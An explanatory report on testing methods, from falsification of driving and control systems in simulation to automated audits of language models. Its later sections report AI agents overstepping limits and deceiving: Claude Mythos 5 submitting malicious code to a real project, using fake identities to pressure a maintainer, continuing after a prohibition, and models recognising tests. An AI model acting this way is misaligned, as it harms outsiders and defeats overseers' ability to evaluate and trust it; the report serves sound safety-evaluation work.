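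Whether this is a flaw depends on what the trial is for. Penda's managers need to know what happens when their own officers use AI Consult on a normal day, including when they ignore it, and a trial that forced officers to follow every alert would not show this. Someone assessing whether a model could help a determined person do harm has more reason to worry that a trial will underestimate the model's effect, because that person might spend months learning to use the model.

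Researchers can partly separate the quality of a tool's advice from how people use it by recording what the tool advised and what the user did. In the Nairobi trial, most of the red alerts were sound, but officers followed few of them fully. Training the officers or redesigning the alerts might therefore help patients more than a better language model would. Researchers could test the training by giving all the officers the tool and randomly choosing some to be trained.

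### Trials that take longer than a model stays current

AI companies released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. The Nairobi results appeared about a year after the last patient enrolled and apply to a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. MASAI would have been slow with any software, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

Some findings remain useful when the model changes. Later researchers can still compare a new model with the control groups' results, which show how often novices succeed without AI and how often treatment fails in Penda's clinics. People's responses to warnings may also change more slowly than the models do.

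A platform trial shortens the wait by keeping the same organisation and control group while researchers add new versions of a system and drop old ones. METR's essay suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, or even one trial that recruits continuously, with quicker benchmark tests for the models released in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the costs were fixed, and adding another model would have been fairly simple. Researchers should compare each new model with control participants from the same period, because people who joined a year earlier may have had less experience with AI.

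A staged release gathers evidence while people are already using the system. A clinic network could introduce a new version at a few randomly chosen clinics, compare them with a control group of clinics still waiting for it, and extend it to more clinics each month if the results are good. Staff may accept waiting more readily than a permanent ban on the tool, since everyone gets it eventually.

In both approaches, people use a system before the evidence on it is complete. According to METR's essay, this is acceptable only where a company can reverse its decision and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards, but not once it has published the model's weights and other people have downloaded them.

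## Falsifying control and driving systems in simulation

Field trials reveal only failures that occur while somebody is watching. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, went undetected for a month after the company released the software. In a simulator, engineers can stage thousands of dangerous situations a day without putting anyone at risk, and they can use each result to decide what to try next.

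Falsification automates this. After each simulation, the search program computes a score for how close the system came to breaking the stated requirement, then uses the scores so far to pick the next scenario.

### How a requirement becomes a score

Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. In a 20-second simulation, "the distance to the pedestrian always exceeds 2 metres" becomes

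G[0, 20] (*d* > 2),

where *d* is the distance in metres and G, for "globally", means at every moment from 0 to 20 seconds.

A plain pass or fail would give the search program little to go on, because almost every run passes. STL therefore comes with a score, known as robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. For the pedestrian rule, the score is the smallest distance in the run minus 2. Longer rules get their scores from their parts:

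| Rule | Notation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The distance exceeds 2 metres now | *d* > 2 | *d* − 2 |
| A holds at every moment from *a* to *b* seconds | G[*a*, *b*] A | The smallest score of A in that time |
| A holds at some moment from *a* to *b* seconds | F[*a*, *b*] A | The largest score of A in that time |
| A and B | A ∧ B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | A ∨ B | The larger of the two scores |
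| Not A | ¬A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| If A, then B | A → B | The larger of B's score and A's score with its sign reversed |

Rules can also contain other rules. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) gives the example of a wind turbine whose blade angle may not differ from its target by more than 1.6 for longer than five seconds. If *e* is the size of the difference, the rule is G[30, 630] F[0, 5] (*e* ≤ 1.6). To score it, a program finds the best value in the five seconds after each point in the run, then takes the worst of those values.

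Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car, and the search program varies only the pedestrian's speed. Each run's score is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, minus a required 2 metres. At 1.2 metres per second, the car gets no closer than 3.4 metres, so the run scores 1.4. At 1.8 metres per second, the smallest distance is 2.3 metres and the score is 0.3. Both runs pass, but the score fell by 1.1 as the speed rose by 0.6 metres per second. At that rate it would reach zero at about 1.96 metres per second, so the program tries 2.0. The car passes within 1.8 metres of the pedestrian, so the run scores −0.2 and is a counterexample, although the car didn't hit anyone.

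Real searches vary many quantities at once, and the score rarely follows a straight line. It may dip in several places but fall below zero in only one. A program that always moves towards lower scores can then get stuck in a dip that stays above zero.

### Ways to choose the next scenario

Random sampling draws every scenario independently of the earlier results. It is the usual baseline, and it works well when violations are common.

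An evolutionary search begins with a batch of random scenarios, keeps those with the lowest scores, and makes the next batch by combining and slightly altering them. It might combine a run with a fast pedestrian in the open and a run with a slow one behind a parked van to produce a run with a fast pedestrian behind a van.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores of the scenarios simulated so far. The model predicts the score of any untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then simulates a scenario whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. This reduces the number of simulations needed, which helps when each takes hours, but the model becomes harder to fit as the number of varied quantities grows.

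A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the whole system, learned from a few runs. The program can search the surrogate for violations with very little computation, but it must run each candidate on the original system, because the violation may exist only in the surrogate. If the original system shows no violation, the program adds that run to the training data to improve the surrogate.

With coverage guidance, the program favours scenarios unlike those it has already tried. For neural networks, researchers often measure coverage by how much of the network's internal activity the tests have triggered. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on the approach in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They point out that the approach assumes wider coverage makes errors more likely to turn up, and they list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open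 problem. Tests may trigger many new patterns of activity using only harmless scenes.

Some tools rule out scenarios before simulating them. If a control program chooses among *k* branches at each of *H* steps, it can follow *k*ᴴ paths, which is about 3.5 billion for three branches and 20 steps. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) calculates bounds on the score for whole groups of paths and discards every group whose lowest possible score is above zero. On a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find violations by up to 98%. The bounds rely on a neural network that imitates the physical system, so the method is safe only if the engineers know how large the network's errors can be.

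The newest method is to ask a language model for the next scenario. The prompt contains the rule, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier runs. Unlike a numerical optimiser, the model can use what it has learned about cars to make a sensible first guess.

### Results on standard test problems

Researchers compare falsification tools in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for eight tools. Each tool had ten runs on each requirement it attempted, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Where possible, the organisers checked the submitted counterexamples by simulating them again.

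One test problem is a car with an automatic gearbox. The search program sets the throttle and the brake, which can change every five seconds in the version of the problem below. One rule is that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Another is that after a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in that gear for at least 2.5 seconds. The averages include only successful runs:

| Method | Tool | Speed rule: successful runs | Speed rule: average simulations | Gear rule: average simulations |
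|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 0 of 10 | – | 48 |
| Surrogate model | ARIsTEO | 0 of 10 | – | 31 |
| Simulated annealing | ATheNA | 0 of 10 | – | 119 |
| Bayesian optimisation | ConBO-LS | 5 of 10 | 1,132 | 37 |
| Evolutionary search | ForeSee | 8 of 10 | 473 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | CRLFal | 10 of 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Language model | GLLMPro | 10 of 10 | 1 | 161 |

Every method broke the gear rule in all ten runs.

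Full throttle with no braking is enough to break the speed rule, but random sampling almost never produces that input. If the throttle had to be above 90% in all four five-second periods, one random draw in 10,000 would qualify, and fewer still would also have the brake nearly off. The language model's first input broke the speed rule in every run, but on the gear rule it needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling.

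Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, partly because the tools ran under different conditions. For instance, the Bayesian tool had 1,500 simulations in total for all the rules for the car, while the others could use 1,500 for each rule.

In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (September 2026), Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak tested a different tool based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It came first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements in a comparison with the tools from the 2025 competition. On six requirements, it found a violation with the first simulation in every run.

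Much of the advantage came from the input names. When the researchers gave the smaller GPT-5-nano only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed rule and failed in one run of ten. With the rule and words such as "throttle" and "brake" in the prompt, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. The test problems have been public for years, so the names may also have helped the model recall a known solution. A language model will probably help less on a new system with obscure signal names.

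GPT-5-mini failed to find a violation for four of the 21 requirements, though it had only 100 simulations per run. The gear requirements are difficult partly because gears are whole numbers, so the score often stays the same when the input changes and doesn't indicate which input to try next. The model also took about 82 seconds per attempt on the car, so it saves time only when simulations are slow.

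Another test problem is a neural network that keeps a magnet floating at a target height. After the target changes, the magnet must settle close to it within about two seconds. GPT-5-mini found a violation in one of ten runs, while random sampling found one in every run after an average of 39 simulations.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson used a surrogate on the same problem in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026). They trained a neural network to imitate the magnet's motion, converted the network into a short formula, and calculated the input that would give the formula its lowest score. They needed an average of 3.0 runs of the original system to break the rule, and 2.4 to break a version with a wider tolerance, which GPT-5-mini never broke. On another rule, about the first three seconds, they succeeded in only six of ten attempts,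 with an average of 4.8 runs, whereas GPT-5-mini succeeded at once every time.

The surrogate was accurate where it mattered. In one example it predicted a score of −2.13, and the original system scored −2.01. But the comparison with other tools isn't quite fair, because Kötz and colleagues let the target height change up to five times a second, which gives the magnet less chance to settle. The competition requires at least three seconds between jumps in one version of the problem and allows only three constant targets in the other.

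### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure, because the run with the lowest score is not always the most useful. A search for the lowest score might make a pedestrian sprint into the road, turn back and sprint out again, which no car could be expected to handle. Engineers would rather know about a more likely failure, such as one involving an ordinary jogger at dusk.

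The method needs a model of how likely each event in the surroundings is. If *p*ₜ is the probability of what happens at step *t*, the program tries to maximise

Σ ln *p*ₜ + *B* for a run that ends in a failure, or

Σ ln *p*ₜ − *m* for a run that doesn't,

where *B* is a bonus and *m* is the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. A failure that needs a one-in-a-thousand chain of events loses 6.9 points, while one that needs a one-in-a-million chain loses 13.8, so the program prefers the first. The penalty *m* guides it towards near misses before it has found any failure.

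Its best-known use is on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows rules written by experts. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the engineers of ACAS X instead described how encounters unfold and what outcomes they wanted to avoid, and a computer derived the advice from that description. Jet airliners now have roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, so nobody could assess such a system by waiting for accidents.

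In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X that they had only as compiled programs, whose internal state they couldn't see. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew when they had no instructions.

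The search used 100 starting positions with two aircraft, simulated 2,000 encounters from each, and found a near collision from 18 of those positions. In one near collision, the aircraft passed through the same altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react. The instruction to climb was sensible when the system issued it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the other aircraft was above.

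With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near collision. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In a rare arrangement, all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same vertical rate, so they got no further apart in height. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that one system handled and the other didn't. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of these 27,000 runs contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search found 39 runs that contained a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. A safer system can still fail in situations that the old one handled, and this kind of search gives engineers examples of those failures to examine. In 2018 the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS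 X as the successor to TCAS.

### How found failures become a failure rate

The 18 near collisions in 100 searches do not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters, because each search tried 2,000 versions of an encounter that was already likely to go wrong and steered towards the worst ones. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need to simulate encounters drawn from a known distribution.

In about six million encounters based on American radar data, a later prototype of ACAS X had an estimated near-collision probability of 1.7 per 10,000, against 2.2 for TCAS. In another set of 100,000 encounters, the figures were 187 and 411 per 10,000. ACAS X had the lower rate in both sets, but its rate was more than 100 times higher in the second. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the encounters used to estimate it.

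Ordinary random sampling is wasteful when failures are rare. Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If scenario *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real use and *Q*(*x*) in the simulation, each failure counts with the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). For *N* simulations,

failure rate ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of the weights of the failing runs.

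Suppose a pedestrian runs out from behind a van at dusk in one of every 10,000 encounters. Engineers simulate 1,000 encounters, make half of them of this kind, and give each of those a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the car hits the pedestrian in 50 of them and has no collisions in the other 500, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one collision in 100,000 encounters. The usual standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million simulations to be as precise.

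A search program can help choose *Q*, because the failures it finds show which scenarios to make more common. The cross-entropy method chooses *Q* in stages, each time shifting the sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure. The engineers must still know *P*. If pedestrians actually run out from behind vans at dusk in one encounter in 1,000, the collision rate is ten times higher than the estimate.

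The 14% can also be badly misleading. Ordinary encounters make up almost all real driving, but the engineers simulated only 500 of them. By the zero-failure bound, 500 runs without a collision show only that the failure rate in ordinary encounters is probably below 0.6%, which is 600 times the overall estimate. A single collision in those runs would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate to one in 500. Importance sampling therefore works well for kinds of failure that the engineers know about, but they may sample a kind they have overlooked too rarely to notice it.

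### What a counterexample proves and a failed search leaves open

A safety requirement is a claim about every scenario in a stated set, so one valid counterexample refutes it, however many runs have passed. A counterexample is valid only if it lies within that set, the simulator runs the system the requirement covers, and the scoring program scores the run correctly. Anyone with the simulator can check these conditions by replaying the run.

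The competition has shown why replaying matters. The tool FalCAuN checks signals only at certain moments, and some of its reported violations disappeared when the organisers checked the full signal. In another case, the checker rejected inputs to a fuel controller because the file format had rounded throttle values slightly below 61.2 degrees up to that forbidden value.

A search that finds no failures does not establish that the system is safe. In 2025, a tool called FReaK made a neural network controller for a steam condenser break its pressure limits in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that attempted the problem that year could make the controller break those limits.

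Random sampling is an exception, because passing runs drawn from a known distribution do bound the failure rate. In the ten random attempts to break the car's speed rule, up to 15,000 simulations passed, so with 95% confidence, at most about 0.02% of inputs drawn that way break it. The bound is correct, but it applies only to inputs drawn from the same uniform distribution, with a new random throttle position every five seconds. Drivers don't behave that way, and the car still breaks the rule whenever someone holds the throttle down.

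The same calculation fails for runs that an optimiser chose. They are not independent, because each choice depends on earlier scores, and they may cluster around a local minimum in the score that is not a violation. Part-X, one of the tools in the competition, is meant to provide a bound for such runs by fitting a statistical model to the scores. For a rule about the gap between the last two cars in a line of five, Part-X found no violation and put the upper 95% limit on the violating share of the inputs at zero. But ForeSee and CRLFal each found confirmed violations of the same rule in eight of ten runs.

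Engineers can learn more from a search that finds no faults if they also test the search itself. They can plant known faults in copies of the system and count how many the search finds under the same limits. If it finds 19 of 20, then finding nothing in the original is some evidence that the original has no faults similar to the planted ones.

### Unrealistic scenarios and badly written rules

Many counterexamples are logically valid but have little practical use. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which a pilot flew hard in the opposite direction to the instruction for five seconds before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards one that was about to pass above or below. They considered such sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier alert about nearby traffic that real pilots receive.

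The developers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier in these cases, but then it would have given more unnecessary warnings in ordinary flights. They had to weigh a very rare danger against a frequent nuisance, which they couldn't do from a counterexample alone.

Engineers can exclude absurd scenarios by restricting the inputs, for example by capping how quickly a pedestrian may change direction. If the cap is too strict, they also exclude children who dart into the road and then run back. Adaptive stress testing penalises unusual behaviour instead of forbidding it, but its results are only as good as the probabilities in its model.

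Sometimes a run fails because the rule is badly written. If a car is waiting at a crossing and a pedestrian walks past a metre from its bumper, the run scores −1 on the 2-metre rule, though the car has done nothing wrong. The rule should apply only while the car is moving. The rule is also too weak, because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it.

Time limits cause similar trouble. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe a run in which the car's speed peaked at 119.6 during the first 20 seconds and passed 120 shortly afterwards. The run scored 0.4, which is correct for a rule that covers only the first 20 seconds, but the rule is wrong if the engineers meant that the car should never exceed 120.

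Translating a requirement from English into a formula can change its meaning. Yusuf and Gaaloul describe a rule for a fuel controller as requiring an error to stay below a limit "within 5 sec" of a sudden throttle change. Under the formula, the controller has one second to recover, and the error must then stay below the limit until the fifth second. Someone reading only the English might think the controller has five seconds to recover.

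If-then rules can also mislead the search. Another rule for the car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. If the engine reaches 3,400 in a run, the condition is false and the rule holds at any speed. The score is the larger of the engine's excess of 400 and the speed margin, which is at most 35, so it gives the search no information about speed. ForeSee scores selected parts of a rule separately, which avoids comparing quantities in different units.

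### The simulation gap

A counterexample found in a simulator shows that the simulated system violates a requirement, but the real system may behave differently. Engineers call this difference the simulation gap. It can cause false alarms, for example when the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones, and it can hide failures, for example when the simulated camera never has rain on its lens.

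Suppose track measurements show that the simulator's smallest distances are accurate to within half a metre. On a real road, the run that scored −0.2 could then score anything from −0.7 to 0.3, and the run that scored 0.3 could score as low as −0.2, so either might be a violation or a pass. Only the run that scored 1.4 is a clear pass. The engineers should therefore repeat both of the closer runs on a test track with a dummy, not just the one that failed in the simulator.

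Engineers should run each track test several times, because nobody can reproduce the dummy's timing, the grip of the road and the light exactly. If the car comes too close in three repetitions of ten, the failure is real even though most repetitions pass. If it never does, either the simulation of this scenario is inaccurate or the failure needs more exact timing than the engineers achieved.

Engineers also need to repeat on the track a random sample of the runs that passed comfortably in simulation, because repeating only the simulated failures can't reveal what the simulator misses. If they repeat 60 comfortable passes and none fails, the zero-failure bound implies that at most about 5% of such passes would fail on the track. This bound is far too weak to establish that a car is safe, but the test would expose a simulator that was often wrong.

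The gap between simulation and reality is harder to measure for some parts of a system than for others. Engineers can time a car's braking and adjust the simulator to match. It is much harder to check that a pedestrian detector responds to computer-generated people as it does to real ones, because small differences between images can change its output. Searching for low scores may also lead to scenes where the image generator makes mistakes, since the detector can easily miss a badly drawn pedestrian.

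Lee and colleagues simplified their simulator in ways that could shift the results in either direction. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always obeyed, exactly five seconds after a first instruction and normally three seconds after a later one. Real sensors are noisy, and real pilots may respond sooner, later or not at all. The altitude-crossing failure depends directly on the five-second delay, so a pilot who reacted in two seconds might have avoided it. A pilot who took eight seconds might have had a near collision in an encounter that the simulator counted as safe.

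## Searching for counterexamples to claims about language models

A company might claim that its chatbot does not deceive users, or that its coding agent does not act outside its instructions. One valid counterexample refutes such a claim, just as one simulated run in which a car comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian refutes the claim that it never does. But engineers testing the car can describe the pedestrian's approach with a few numbers and score each run with a formula. Testers of a language model have to search through open-ended text, and no formula measures how close a reply came to deceiving someone.

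Testers might check whether a shop's AI sales assistant follows a rule against deceiving customers. A customer asks whether a bicycle will arrive by Saturday, and the stock system gives the following Tuesday. Answering "Yes, it will" is plainly deceptive. "Most orders arrive within three days" may be true, but it leaves the customer with a false belief, and careful readers could disagree about whether it breaks the rule. Testers can avoid this disagreement by choosing a narrower rule, such as that the assistant never gives a delivery date earlier than the one in the stock system. This rule is much easier to check, but an assistant can obey it and still mislead customers in other ways.

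The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers it significantly harder to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to test what the model can do.

### How an automated audit works

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of the search for counterexamples. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend.

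A researcher or a language model first writes a scenario for the audit. For the sales assistant, the scenario might add that the manager wants more sales closed this week. A second language model, the auditor, then plays everyone and everything the assistant deals with. It writes the customer's messages and makes up the stock system's response when the assistant looks up the order. If the assistant hedges, the simulated customer might insist on a yes or no.

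When the conversation ends, another model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception and other misconduct and summarises what happened. Researchers can then read the worst transcripts themselves.

Simulated tools ease the oracle problem because the scenario fixes the facts. The judge can use the scenario to confirm that the bicycle will come on Tuesday, much as testers on a foggy track know where they put the dummy.

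*Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reports on the first study, which covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 misbehaved least often, and deception was more common in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Grok-4. Some models reported harmless actions as wrongdoing because cues in the story suggested a scandal. These models are now old, but the last finding still matters to anyone who writes scenarios, because a model may respond to the kind of story it is in rather than to the facts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the simulations more realistic.

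Petri explores many kinds of misconduct at once. A companion tool measures one kind more closely. The researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) uses this tool to compare 16 models on four behaviours. It also reports a test on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, which the tool reliably distinguished from the ordinary versions. This is the same check as planting known faults in a control system to see whether the search finds them.

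### Errors by the judge

Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between Bloom's scores and their own hand-labelled judgements, but correlation doesn't guarantee agreement. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high out of ten, its scores would correlate perfectly with the human scores, but it would put too many transcripts above any fixed threshold.

Small error rates matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain real deception, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 9 real cases and about 20 false ones, so the apparent rate is 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. If testers know both error rates, they can correct the estimate:

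true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate),

which here is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 1%. To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of transcripts by hand, and the error rates may change when the scenarios do.

In a search for a counterexample, the false alarms are a minor problem, since someone can read all 29 flagged transcripts in a day or two. The missed case is harder to find because it is among the 971 transcripts that the judge passed. A reader who checked 100 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it.

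Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* notes that judge models may inherit biases from their training. They can also accept mistakes in the transcripts they review. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed a serious real incident because it accepted the model's incorrect claim that it was in a simulation.

### The July 2026 test

The best-documented counterexample of 2026 was found by accident in July, when UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet against people or organisations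 unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means. It then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project rejected the code, and AISI found no harm from the incident. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. The activity had begun on July 25, but nobody had been monitoring the evaluation for this kind of behavior.

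The run refutes any claim that Mythos 5 never deceives people. It is less clear whether it refutes the claim that the model stays within its instructions, because AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Before the run, it was not obvious that a model with alignment training would need that instruction.

In other runs, the model did break a written rule. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some of the instructions mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. An impossible task may push a model towards breaking rules, but AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the instructions were sound.

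### What the replays changed

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so one explanation was that it had mistaken a real maintainer for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run with different information.

A model can process only so much text at once, so during long tasks it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or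 asked it direct questions about what it was doing.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. Even with all 16, it completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer in all 25 replays. Since there were no exceptions, the zero-failure bound implies that its true rate of doing so in that situation was probably at least 89%.

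An explicit order worked much better than information. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued attacking in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 30%, which is still alarming after a direct prohibition.

Correcting the mistake did not change the model's conduct, so missing information can't be a sufficient explanation. The model could also work out that the attack was harmful, since it gave that answer when asked. The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Of the seven models in the main comparison, six often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all.

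The gap between models' answers and their behavior depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap in only three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the answer "simulated", whereas random errors would sometimes have favoured "real". The most common argument, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them.

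The replays do not establish the cause of the behavior. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training details. Most of their evidence about the model's reasons comes from its own written reasoning and answers. Because each replay began when an attack was already under way, the results are better evidence of whether the model would stop than of why it started.

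### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

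That earlier case was one of four that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. At first Anthropic said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes Claude's conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness.

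Anthropic had audited Mythos 5 before release. In the system card, its published report on the model's tests, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic placed it ahead of all but one of the company's other models). The audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Automated scenario writing widens a search, but it can still miss a whole type of situation that the researchers don't foresee and the model writing the scenarios doesn't generate.

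### A wider test of eight models

AISI next had a version of Petri run 100 varied scenarios modelled on the July incident. Each began after several failed attempts at a cybersecurity exercise, and everything in it was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that models gave when they did not:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
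|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
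| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 are both zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to carry the attack out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have gone further. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

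Claude Opus 5 was the auditor and classified the results, but it was also one of the models tested. If it tends to treat a certain excuse as valid when it acts, it may do the same when it classifies results. Having a model from another developer classify them too would show whether this affected the ranking.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort an audit in either direction. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in use, so a good result can overstate its safety. A bad result can overstate the danger, because a model that recognises a simulation may take actions it would not take against real people.

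Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 29% of audit transcripts, the audit will find misbehavior in about 14% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test 95% of the time, the audit will find misbehavior in only 1%, and the company may conclude that its training has worked.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, privately considered that it might be under test in 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and about working with little supervision. Testers therefore can't simply discard the transcripts in which the model mentions a test, because they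 would lose many of the most important scenarios and keep the mild ones.

Written reasoning does not reveal all of a model's evaluation awareness either. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 "significant", and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

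The main dispute about the newer models is why they attacked less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be the reason, and it has some evidence for this, since adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI replies that the newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that they were being tested, so it can't confidently credit the training. Both explanations may be partly right, and the figures in the table can't distinguish between them.

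GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32%, by contrast, could be higher than its rate with real targets, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues answer that the attacks were outside its instructions even in a simulation. They also argue that evaluators shouldn't accept a model's claim that nothing is real as an excuse for bad conduct, since models say this about real situations too. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol reports such statements in 0.76% of internal traffic.

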